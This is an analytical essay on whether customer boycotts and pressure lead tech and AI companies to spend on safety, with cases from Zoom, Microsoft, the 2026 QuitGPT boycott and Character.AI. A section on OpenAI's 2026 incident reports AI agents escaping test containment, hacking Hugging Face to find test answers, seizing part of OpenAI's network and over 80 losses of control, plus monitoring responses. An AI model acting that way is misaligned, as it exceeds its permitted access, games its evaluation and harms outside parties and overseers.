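Regulators were involved from the beginning. New York's attorney general wrote to Zoom about its security two days before Yuan announced the freeze. The FTC had started investigating before the pandemic, and gave the case priority in spring 2020 when advocates and lawmakers called for a closer look, according to IAPP's *FTC orders Zoom to tighten data security practices*. In November 2020 the FTC announced a settlement that required Zoom to run a security programme and check software updates for flaws before releasing them. An independent assessor must review the programme every two years for 20 years. Two of the five commissioners voted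 against it, including Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, who thought the terms were too weak, according to MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Zoom Settlement, Despite Acting Chair's Dissent*.

Customers and bad publicity probably explain why Zoom acted so fast, since it made most of the changes months before it settled with the FTC. But the FTC made it hard for Zoom to abandon the security work after the publicity faded, which customers could not have done.

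Zoom never published the cost of its freeze on new features. It may have been fairly low, because people were joining in huge numbers anyway. A similar freeze might cost an AI company more, because its subscribers often leave for a rival's better model.

### Microsoft, 2002

In 2001 Code Red and Nimda attacked IIS, Microsoft's software for running websites. Both were worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. Businesses that used IIS had to repair the damage, and they could switch to alternatives such as Apache, which was free. In September the advisory firm Gartner recommended that companies hit by both worms "immediately investigate alternatives to IIS", according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001). Its analyst admitted that the rivals had security holes too, but argued that the almost weekly patches IIS needed made it more expensive to own.

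Microsoft took the threat seriously. Within weeks it was holding conference calls with key customers around the world, according to *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (Cherry, 2001). On 15 January 2002 its chairman, Bill Gates, sent all employees a memo on what he called Trustworthy Computing. When they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, Gates wrote, "we need to choose security". The Register, which reprinted the memo, suspected it was a publicity exercise.

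But Microsoft then had 8,500 Windows engineers stop development for about ten weeks to learn to write secure code and search Windows for flaws. In *Gates Memo*, a January 2003 email to customers, Gates said Microsoft had spent more than $200 million on Windows security in 2002, and significantly more on its other products. The pause accounted for most of the first $100 million, according to *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002).

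The $200 million was about 0.7 per cent of Microsoft's annual revenue of $28 billion. The same share of OpenAI's revenue today would be about $350 million a year. In the earlier example, that would be enough to raise the safety share of computing power from 2 to 5 per cent. Microsoft also blamed the security work for delaying its next version of Windows for servers, although Directions on Microsoft (2002) said other development problems might have contributed.

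Customers were an important reason for Microsoft's security initiative. Microsoft's Mike Nash said in an interview carried by Datamation that their feedback had helped persuade the company to spend the ten weeks and the money. But complaints alone had achieved little. An analyst quoted in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) was surprised that Microsoft was only now responding, because its users had been "loudly complaining" for some time. The worms made the problem hard to ignore, and Gartner's advice made customers more likely to leave.

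Microsoft's own staff had also prepared a solution. The security engineer Michael Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that a smaller team had already paused development in 2001 for security training and bug-hunting. That December, Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Gates and gave him a new book on writing secure code, which Gates read within days. Outside pressure may achieve more when employees, such as safety researchers at an AI company, already have a plan that managers can adopt.

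### What Microsoft's security work achieved

Lipner and Howard (2005) reported in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* that Windows Server 2003 needed fewer serious security bulletins in its first year than Windows 2000 had. The new version of IIS needed only one in two years. Both worked for Microsoft, and they warned that the samples were small. By then the company was making the new process, which included a final check by a security team independent of the developers, compulsory for most of its software.

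Two days after Gates sent customers the progress report in January 2003, the Slammer worm spread through Microsoft's database software. The Blaster worm followed in August, using a flaw that the review of Windows had missed. In *Programming Windows*, people who worked on Windows describe how the attacks led to Service Pack 2, a large security update for Windows XP.

Microsoft's customers suffered again in 2023, when hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at the US State and Commerce Departments. The Commerce Department could not trace the intruders' earlier activity because Microsoft had kept the necessary logs only for customers with a more expensive licence, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a US government panel, found that Microsoft's corporate culture "deprioritized"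 investment in security, as quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response*. It also concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away" from the principles of Gates's memo, GeekWire reports.

Microsoft started a new security programme in November 2023 and expanded it in May 2024, after the board had published its report. Smith (2024), in *Microsoft’s Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection*, told Congress that the company's security work was partly a response to that report. By April 2025 Microsoft had put in the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working for 11 months, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025). That is about 19 times as much engineering time as the 2002 pause took. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as reached, three as nearly complete and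 twelve as making significant progress.

### Comparing the four cases

| | Uber | WhatsApp | Zoom | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main customers under discussion | Individual riders | Individual users | Individuals, schools and companies | Businesses and governments |
| Did a substitute exist? | Yes, Lyft | Yes, but friends had to move too | Yes, such as Microsoft Teams | Yes for web servers; much harder for Windows on office computers |
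| Was the fault visible? | Yes | The notice was; the data sharing was not | Intruders were; false encryption claims were not | The worms were; the flaws behind them were not |
| Was the remedy technical work? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did safety spending rise? | No sign that the campaign raised it | No sign of it | Yes, in staff time and delay; no total published | Yes, by an unknown share of the $200 million spent in 2002 |

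One reading of the table is that demands for safety work succeed when the buyers bear the harm and include large organisations. Zoom and Microsoft meet both conditions. WhatsApp's users worried about their own data, but no large organisation took up their cause. Uber's critics were mostly angry on behalf of refugees and striking taxi drivers, and acted as individuals.

This is plausible because people notice harm to themselves, and a large organisation employs specialists who can identify the fault and check whether the company has fixed it. If it is true, AI companies would also have more reason to listen as businesses provide more of their revenue.

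However, the Uber and WhatsApp cases are weak evidence for this reading, because critics never asked either company for engineering work. They wanted Uber to distance itself from Trump and WhatsApp to keep its terms unchanged. Only Zoom and Microsoft faced a clear demand for safety work, and both agreed to it. A proper test would also need companies that refused such a demand.

The cases are also famous, partly because the companies responded dramatically. If a hundred large customers had quietly asked their suppliers for better security and been ignored, hardly anyone would have written about it.

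With only four cases, an irrelevant factor can easily appear to explain the result. Suppose someone considers ten factors, each of which has nothing to do with safety spending and is present in any given case with a probability of one half. The chance that a particular factor is present at Zoom and Microsoft and absent at Uber and WhatsApp is one in 16. The chance that at least one of the ten fits is

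1 − (15/16)¹⁰ ≈ 48 per cent.

Several other explanations are plausible. Zoom and Microsoft both had faults that engineers could fix, and both sold software to organisations that were likely to keep paying for years. Regulators may also have mattered. The FTC was investigating Zoom, and in August 2002 it settled with Microsoft over the security of Passport, the company's online identity service. But regulators also pressed WhatsApp, so regulatory pressure alone cannot explain the difference.

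Microsoft's later history is the strongest evidence against this reading. Before 2023 its customers, including the US government, were the ones who would suffer from a breach, yet the review board found that the company had neglected security. Large buyers who bear the harm may therefore get safety work only after a failure makes the danger obvious. They may also be unable to leave, since a government department can replace a web server much more easily than the email and office software that all its staff use.

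A campaign against catastrophic AI risks would need large business customers to demand technical work mainly to protect strangers, and none of the four cases involved large organisations doing that. The closest case is the 2020 Facebook boycott, in which large advertisers joined a campaign against hate speech and won mostly new rules.

Some safety work that customers demand for their own benefit also protects other people. Servers infected with the Code Red worm attacked other people's computers, so Microsoft's customers made the internet safer for everyone when they pressed for better security. Similarly, a bank that buys an AI agent will want it to resist hackers, which could also protect people outside the bank whom hackers might use it to attack.

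## Campaigns to cancel ChatGPT and other AI products in 2026

QuitGPT, the best-known boycott of a frontier AI company, has relied mainly on individual users, whereas Zoom and Microsoft improved their security partly because organisations threatened to leave.

### How QuitGPT began

In January 2026, public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political fund. A loose group of activists responded by asking people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. They also objected that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that carries out deportations, screened job applicants with a tool that ran on an OpenAI model.

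In early February, the one condition QuitGPT's website gave for ending the boycott was that OpenAI's executives stop all donations to Trump, to Republicans and to a fund of more than $125 million that opposes politicians who want to regulate AI.

The website listed other reasons to leave, including ChatGPT's advertising plans and its effects on users' mental health. It described GPT-4o as one of the worst models for reinforcing delusions. In the same weeks, the #keep4o protesters were opposing OpenAI's decision to withdraw that model. Wu found that they wanted continued access to it, more control over when OpenAI changed models, and for people to stop describing its users as addicted or delusional.

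According to TechRadar, anger over the loss of GPT-4o also helped QuitGPT. So when OpenAI removed the model on 13 February, it addressed one of QuitGPT's complaints but gave other customers a new reason to cancel. OpenAI managers who saw cancellations rise that month would have struggled to tell which group was responsible.

### The Pentagon agreement

QuitGPT grew fastest after a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. In February, the department demanded unrestricted access to Claude. It threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk if the company refused, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). Anthropic would not let its technology be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, as Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026) explains.

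On Friday 27 February, Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's services. Hours later, OpenAI agreed to provide AI for classified military systems, according to Capacity's *OpenAI CEO updates 'opportunistic and sloppy' Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

Demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters on 3 March, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). The campaign then spread to universities. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview from May, the organisers said that one supporter in Edinburgh had collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth more than $1 million a year. Losing that contract would cost OpenAI as much revenue as about 4,200 people cancelling a $20 monthly plan.

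In June, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described a youth-led campaign that was gaining attention as OpenAI considered going public. QuitGPT seems to have made much less news since then, while OpenAI's number of paying users has kept growing.

### Pledges, app data and revenue

The organisers' totals rose from 17,000 to 4.5 million in about three months, but the organisers did not always count the same thing. The early totals appear in TechRadar, FOX 4, Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* and Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (2026).

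| Date (2026) | Organisers' total | Whom it covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 17,000 | People who signed a pledge that they had cancelled or would cancel | TechRadar |
| February | 700,000 | Users who had "committed to the boycott" | Tom's Guide |
| 2 March | 1.5 million | People who had taken action, such as cancelling or sharing the campaign's messages | Farrant |
| Early March | 2.5 million | People who had cancelled, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott | FOX 4 |
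| May | 4.5 million | People who had joined through social media or the petition | *Raving Against the Machine* |

By mid-February, QuitGPT had a footnote on its website explaining that its counter included people who had shared the campaign on social media. TechRounder found that the organisers later estimated the total from website signatures, social media shares and app data. Someone who signed the petition and shared two posts might therefore be counted more than once. The jump from 17,000 to 700,000 probably reflects a broader way of counting as well as real growth.

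The organisers' own estimate is much lower. In a May interview, they said they had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations, about one for every 22 people they counted as members. OpenAI could expect roughly eight times as many in an ordinary month if its 50 million individual subscribers left at the rate in the card records. Yet the introduction to the same interview says the campaign got more than four million people to cancel.

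MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* likewise reported in March that 1.5 million people had cancelled paid subscriptions. Farrant had given the same figure days earlier as the total for every kind of action, so the writer may have mistaken that total for the number of cancellations.

The organisers also said that these cancellations had cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. They cannot have observed such a fall, because OpenAI was a private company without a daily share price. At $20 a month, the cancellations would cost OpenAI $48 million a year, and $1.5 billion is about 31 times that. The organisers probably multiplied the lost revenue by the ratio of OpenAI's valuation to its sales. Psst.org, which published the interview, had not verified either of the organisers' figures.

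Independent data come from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, by its analyst Lee (2026), reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 per cent on Saturday 28 February from the day before. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reported that one-star reviews rose 775 per cent that Saturday, while downloads fell 13 per cent, then another 5 per cent on Sunday.

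This is good evidence that people reacted to the agreement, because the change was sudden and Sensor Tower had no part in the campaign. But it covers one weekend in one country, and the number of people who left can't be worked out from a percentage. A rise from 20,000 deletions on Friday to 79,000 on Saturday would give the same figure as a rise from 2,000 to 7,900. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and many of these people may never have paid. The organisers later cited a rise of almost 600 per cent, about twice Sensor Tower's figure, but didn't say what period it covered.

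Claude rose from 131st place in Apple's App Store at the end of January to first place after the agreement, according to MediaPost. The ranking doesn't show how many people downloaded Claude. Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, adds that Anthropic, the company that benefited, reported record daily sign-ups throughout that week and said its paying subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year.

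OpenAI's revenue kept growing after the boycott began. Alberto calculated that losing even ten million users, most of them non-paying, would cost the company well under 1 per cent of its revenue.

ChatGPT was also losing market share before the boycott. Its share of the American market for chatbot apps fell from 69.1 per cent in January 2025 to 45.3 per cent in January 2026, according to Alberto. Over the same period, Gemini's share rose by 10.5 percentage points and Grok's by 13.6, which together about equal ChatGPT's loss. Customers choosing for ordinary reasons therefore gave the largest gain to Grok's maker, xAI, despite its tiny safety staff. Grok's gain also conflicts with the claim on QuitGPT's website that hardly anyone used it.

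### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, the day after the deal, ruled out using the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of their safeguards, and involve its own staff. But the contract allowed the Pentagon to use the models "for all lawful purposes", and on surveillance it prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

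On Monday 2 March, OpenAI published stronger wording that forbids intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government buys from companies. OpenAI also said that military intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use its services without a new agreement.

The announcement did not change the weapons clause, which forbids the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control.

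Even the surveillance concession is hard for outsiders to judge. On 3 March, unnamed sources told Axios that nobody had yet signed the revised agreement, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). The San Antonio Observer reports that critics remained sceptical because the full contract was still secret. The word "intentional" also leaves unclear whether the concession protects Americans whose messages the Pentagon collects while monitoring foreigners.

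OpenAI said it had changed the wording to make its principles as clear as possible. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed" to announce it on the Friday.

Public anger probably hastened the amendment, which came two days after the jump in uninstalls. But OpenAI's employees may have mattered as much as its customers. Altman first promised the amendment in a memo to staff, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*. Townhall reports that almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google had signed a statement during the dispute. QuitGPT's organisers credit both public and employee pressure.

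The change also did not require either side to give up anything it had acknowledged wanting, since OpenAI maintained that the Pentagon had never intended to use its tools for domestic surveillance.

The organisers' original demand was still unmet in May, although the Brockmans could have stopped donating at no direct cost to OpenAI. Stopping might have done the company serious indirect harm. The administration had just punished Anthropic for defying it, so OpenAI's executives had a strong reason to value the administration's goodwill. Campaigners who consider only how much money a concession would cost may therefore expect it too soon.

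### What customers rewarded

None of QuitGPT's conditions for ending the boycott concerned safety spending. By May the organisers had two conditions: OpenAI's executives had to stop donating to Trump and the technology industry's political funds, and OpenAI had to refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI could meet both without hiring more safety researchers or testing its models for longer.

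Meeting the first demand might still lead to more safety work indirectly. If the industry spent less on defeating politicians who favour regulation, states might find it easier to pass laws requiring such work. That would take years, and the pressure on companies would then come from legislators.

People who moved to Claude were rewarding Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms. *Pathways to AGI* takes their arrival as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its market may be more closely aligned than critics had assumed. The episode shows that a principled decision can attract customers, but this decision was unusually easy to understand. OpenAI made a deal within hours of the refusal and the President criticised Anthropic in public, so consumers could tell the two companies apart without an audit.

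The refusal was also harder to fake than an advertisement about safety, because a careless company will be much less willing to copy a decision that loses it government contracts. Anthropic's lost sales arguably count as safety spending, but the company did not put more staff or computing power into making its models safe. Customers were switching to Claude in the same week that TIME reported Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it could not make its models safe.

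Claude was still first in the App Store when Alberto wrote in early March. The card records end in April, too early to measure how long Claude's new customers stayed. If those who subscribed in early March behaved like Anthropic's other new customers, about half had left by June and 60 per cent by September. People who joined on principle may have stayed longer, or may have felt less need to stay once the news moved on. MediaPost noted within about a week that Anthropic's chief executive was reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon again.

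### Bregman's case for a narrow and easy boycott

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman made the most prominent case for QuitGPT in a *Guardian* article, which the *Irish Examiner* reprinted as *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*. He argued that the most effective consumer boycotts are narrow and easy. A narrow boycott has one target. The Montgomery protesters, for example, chose the city's buses instead of trying to end all segregation at once. An easy boycott asks people only to switch to another brand, and good alternatives are available.

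Bregman thought OpenAI was an ideal target because it was losing money and market share, and investors watched its subscriber numbers closely. He wrote that cancelling takes ten seconds and that rival products are as good or better. He contrasted this with #DeleteFacebook, which failed because people who left Facebook also lost their friends, photographs and groups.

Other events in 2026 support part of this argument. The marketing professor Scott Galloway had started a campaign called "Resist and Unsubscribe" against a long list of technology companies. A MediaPost writer would not give up Apple, Amazon and Google, but readily replaced ChatGPT with Claude. QuitGPT's organisers report that Galloway later concentrated on ChatGPT too. TechRadar was less sure that leaving ChatGPT is easy, because some people rely on it in many parts of their lives.

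Bregman's historical examples are weaker evidence. The Montgomery boycott was narrow but not easy, since people walked or shared cars for 381 days. Black passengers were also most of the bus company's customers, and a Supreme Court ruling finally ended segregation on the buses. Bud Light's boycotters had good substitutes, but they were punishing the company more than bargaining with it. Bregman also picked famous successes and didn't count the narrow, easy boycotts that failed.

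His other example, the boycott of Nestlé that began in 1977, is more encouraging for AI safety. Western shoppers refused to buy the company's products because of how it sold baby formula in poor countries, and in 1984 Nestlé agreed to follow an international code on marketing formula. Most of the boycotters were protecting other people's children, so customers sometimes act together to prevent harm to strangers.

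QuitGPT's supporters also disagreed about whether they wanted to change OpenAI or destroy it. On its website, the campaign set a condition for ending the boycott but also promised to "push OpenAI over the edge", and the headline material on Bregman's article referred to taking down ChatGPT. Managers have little reason to concede to a campaign that aims to destroy their company.

Destroying OpenAI would also take far more people. Alberto cites a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues in which groups of 20 had settled on a shared convention. A minority pushing for a different one had no effect when it made up less than a quarter of the group, but converted everyone once it reached a quarter. A quarter of ChatGPT's users in February was 225 million people, though Alberto admits that conventions in small groups are a poor guide to subscriptions. The change to the Pentagon agreement suggests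 that a campaign for a small concession needs far fewer.

### Marcus's case for boycotting generative AI

On 9 September, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called for a boycott of the whole technology in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*. A post by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, had prompted him. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a similar admission about alignment days earlier.

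Marcus doesn't expect extinction, because humans are too widely spread and too resilient. He worries about smaller catastrophes, such as AI-designed pathogens, wars that start with AI-generated disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure. He thinks the danger comes from unreliable machines rather than overly clever ones. Large language models are probabilistic, so they can be right many times and then fail without warning. Companies have also given them access to the internet.

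He argues that the companies admit they are building something dangerous, that they have no adequate plan to control it, and that the US government is too close to them to intervene, so a customer boycott is a last resort. He would end the boycott when the companies "get their house in order", either by making language models reliable or by building AI on more predictable foundations.

This campaign comes closest of those in 2026 to demanding safety spending, because a company that stopped deploying its models until they were reliable would accept an enormous delay for safety. But Marcus does not specify how reliable a model must be or who would decide, so a company could not know when it had met the demand.

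The boycott would also be difficult to carry out. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026), an article supplied by a marketing firm, points out that people can cancel chatbots but cannot avoid the AI inside search engines, email, banking, maps and phones. This objection only partly applies to Marcus, who accepts older kinds of AI such as route planners and recommendation systems. His supporters would still have to work out which everyday services now contain a language model.

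### Boycotting one company or all of them

A boycott of one AI company puts more pressure on it if the customers it loses go to its rivals. Suppose that five companies have 20 million subscribers each, and that 2 per cent of each company's subscribers are willing to join a boycott. If the boycott targets one company, it loses 400,000 customers, and each of its four rivals gains 100,000 if those customers spread out evenly. If the boycott targets all five, each loses 400,000, so none falls behind the others. A boycott of all five may also attract fewer people, because they give up much more by stopping using AI than by changing chatbots.

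A boycott of one company works only if a competitor is better on the issue the boycotters care about. It leaves the industry's total revenue unchanged, so it doesn't help someone who believes, as Marcus does, that every developer is reckless. A boycott of all developers reduces the money available both for building dangerous models and for making models safe.

Marcus's version gives each company little reason to improve alone, because he would lift the boycott when "the frontier labs" had reformed. Organisers could change that by exempting the first company to meet a published standard. In the example, that company could win back its own 400,000 customers and attract the 1.6 million who had left its rivals.

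Marcus expected critics to object that if Americans gave up generative AI, Chinese companies would keep developing it, so the danger would remain and the United States would fall behind. He quotes the commentator Alyssa Farah Griffin, who thought it meaningless for America to regulate itself while China kept advancing. Bregman's boycott largely avoids this objection because most of the money moves from one American company to another.

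Marcus answers that the United States should make a deal with China. He also cites the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued that companies building something they consider dangerous should be very sure that China would build it anyway. Thompson's point is good, because believing that a rival will never stop can keep both sides racing.

But customers can't negotiate a treaty, and Marcus's answer depends on a government he has lost faith in. Three weeks later, Trump met technology executives and said the United States must not lose its lead over China, according to PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). A large boycott might still help by convincing politicians that voters would support a deal.

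Some campaigners have asked for safety without calling for a boycott. *Do not accept*, a website from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, lists safety promises that AI companies have broken. MIRI asks visitors to sign a statement that they do not accept the companies' terms. Signatories can protest this way and keep paying for ChatGPT.

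The protest group Stop the AI Race has a more precise demand, which the writer Robin Sloan admired for its simplicity. It wants the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause developing frontier models if every other major developer in the world credibly does the same. This addresses the objection about China, because no company would have to stop while a Chinese competitor continued. It also makes the promise easy to give, because if one major developer refuses to join, none of the others has to pause.

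## Safety spending that rose after incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for the test's answers. Later that summer, OpenAI slowed its most advanced training and began paying for much more monitoring, although no boycott had demanded either.

### What OpenAI paused, paid for and promised

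On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

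OpenAI also made more use of AI systems that monitor other models during training and testing. It estimated that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The Superalignment promise, by contrast, was for 20 per cent of all the computing power the company had secured.

OpenAI has not published the cost of monitoring in dollars. Suppose it spends $10 billion a year on computing power for research, as in the earlier example, and $2 billion of that goes to running monitored models. At 20% overhead, monitoring would cost $400 million a year, slightly more than OpenAI would lose if 1.5 million subscribers cancelled. OpenAI does not plan to bill customers for monitoring, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

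The investigation was cheaper. OpenAI staff told a security conference on 5 August that it had taken 3 million hours of processor time. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports expert estimates of $4 million to $15 million for that time. OpenAI may have taken it from its research budget, giving up research rather than spending more money. It also moved staff to security and safety work, but did not say how many.

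Delaying releases may have cost OpenAI more than the investigation did. Its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion was about $109 million a day. If a new model would raise revenue by 5 per cent, releasing it two weeks late would cost about $76 million in revenue. But the pause may have delayed releases by less than two weeks, because other research continued.

OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after its monitors detected a research model getting limited internet access. In October it promised to train frontier models without internet access, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026).

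EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises an update that OpenAI published on 18 November. By then OpenAI monitored most uses of its models and required a model to pass one safety review before employees could use it and another before the public could. It had also held back some models that needed more time to meet its standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra.

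Most of this counts as safety spending, because it protects outsiders such as Hugging Face. But the agents had also taken control of part of OpenAI's research network, and any company would pay to keep intruders out of its own network. The 20 per cent figure and the processor hours come from OpenAI, which had reason to make its response look expensive.

### Why OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI's slowdown came after the incident became public. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were accessing the internet when they weren't allowed to, but testing continued. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that pressure also came from within the industry. Safety experts signed a public letter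 calling for countries to coordinate the "pacing" of AI development, a word OpenAI then used for its own slowdown.

OpenAI had a lot to lose from a bad reputation because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Forlini argued that the company's handling of the incident would probably affect the share price. At OpenAI's later valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 1 per cent lower share price would cost its owners $12.5 billion, far more than a year of monitoring costs in the example above.

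But OpenAI's leaders seem to have learned the facts at almost the same time as the public. OpenAI says it linked its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, the day before it told the public. Its leaders might have stopped the work that week out of alarm, even if they had cared nothing about publicity.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives a different account of the discovery. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. If so, an outsider's discovery started the whole response, and nobody can tell what OpenAI would have done if it had found the problem privately.

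OpenAI gave another reason for the new safeguards. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" threshold. A model at that level could attack well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had required safeguards during the development of such models since April 2025. According to Forlini, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay to Astra.

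The finding about Astra explains that delay well, but it cannot explain why the slowdown began, because the slowdown came first. An OpenAI engineer told the conference on 5 August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", and OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra the following night. On 26 August the company described its stronger safeguards as a response to both the incident and Astra. OpenAI's written framework did not force it to act either, since the company's leaders can reject the safeguards that its internal safety group recommends.

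Fear of the law was reasonable too. Forlini points out that hacking another company is a felony when a person does it. Members of Congress were calling for new restrictions, and *OpenAI tightens controls*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes one proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act. Existing European law may have been less of a threat. According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), Europe's rules may not cover the model OpenAI blamed, which it had never meant to release.

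California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state accuses it of putting growth before safety, misleading customers about its safeguards and barely answering subpoenas. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The lawsuit came too late to cause the August slowdown, but it may have influenced later promises. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on the day of the lawsuit that four outside evaluators would monitor its pre-release testing. OpenAI must have started arranging this before it was sued, although it may have known that a lawsuit was likely.

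The lawsuit could also make reputation a better guide for customers. If courts punish false safety claims, it will be riskier for a careless company to make the same claims as a careful one.

There is much less evidence of pressure from business customers. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customers' data or its products. *OpenAI Hugging Face Hack Shows Autonomous Threats Are ‘No Longer Theoretical’* (Alspach, 2026) includes warnings from executives at two technology service firms about the risks of deploying AI without proper security, but these were not threats to leave. OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the quarter that began in July, so any departures were small compared with its growth. Large customers may still have complained in private.

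OpenAI also accepted a delay. Its closest competitor, Anthropic, did not slow down and said it saw no need to, although it had found three cases of its own models breaking into outside systems.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

The discovery, the publicity and the finding about Astra all came within about three weeks, so their order can't settle the question. Comparing two warnings from inside OpenAI helps more. In late May, staff saw agents reach the internet, but testing continued. In September, monitors caught a research model doing the same, and the company stopped its most advanced training and testing for 11 days.

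OpenAI's response changed between May and September. Managers may have feared a second scandal more than the first. But OpenAI had also written clearer rules about who must be told of a warning and who can stop the work, and those rules could have caused the change even if managers no longer worried about bad publicity.

Other evidence could show more directly what moved them:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
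|---|---|
| Public embarrassment | Messages about headlines, recruitment or the share sale from before the decision to pause |
| The finding about Astra | Plans for the same pauses and monitoring from before the break-in |
| Fear of regulation or liability | Legal advice to pause, or changes made soon after subpoenas |
| Business customers | Lost contracts, or demands for new safety terms, from before the slowdown |

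California's lawsuit may reveal some of these documents, because the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand them over. Records of the other losses of control would be especially useful. If OpenAI paused work after the incidents that became public, but not after equally serious ones that stayed secret, then publicity probably caused the pauses.

For now, the incident and the publicity together best explain why OpenAI slowed down in July, and Astra helps explain why some restrictions continued into September. We don't know how much the publicity added to the managers' own alarm.

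### Character.AI and its youngest users

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. A federal judge let the case go ahead in May 2025, and more families sued. In September, parents testified to the US Senate, and the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots.

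On 28 October two senators introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors. The next day Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. It also promised age checks and funding for a nonprofit safety laboratory.

This concession was expensive. The company had about 20 million monthly users, and just under 10 per cent of them said they were under 18, so it risked losing nearly 2 million users. The true number may have been higher, because children often lie about their age online. The revenue the company gave up by turning them away counts as safety spending.

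Many of the teenagers wanted to keep chatting, so the threat of losing customers can't explain the ban. Their parents and other campaigners objected to the chats on their behalf. The company attributed its decision partly to news reports and questions from regulators. But it had responded to the first year of bad publicity with milder protections for teenagers, and went further only after lawsuits and official inquiries had accumulated. Legal risk therefore probably mattered more than reputation, although the parents' public testimony contributed to both.

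### Grok's image editing

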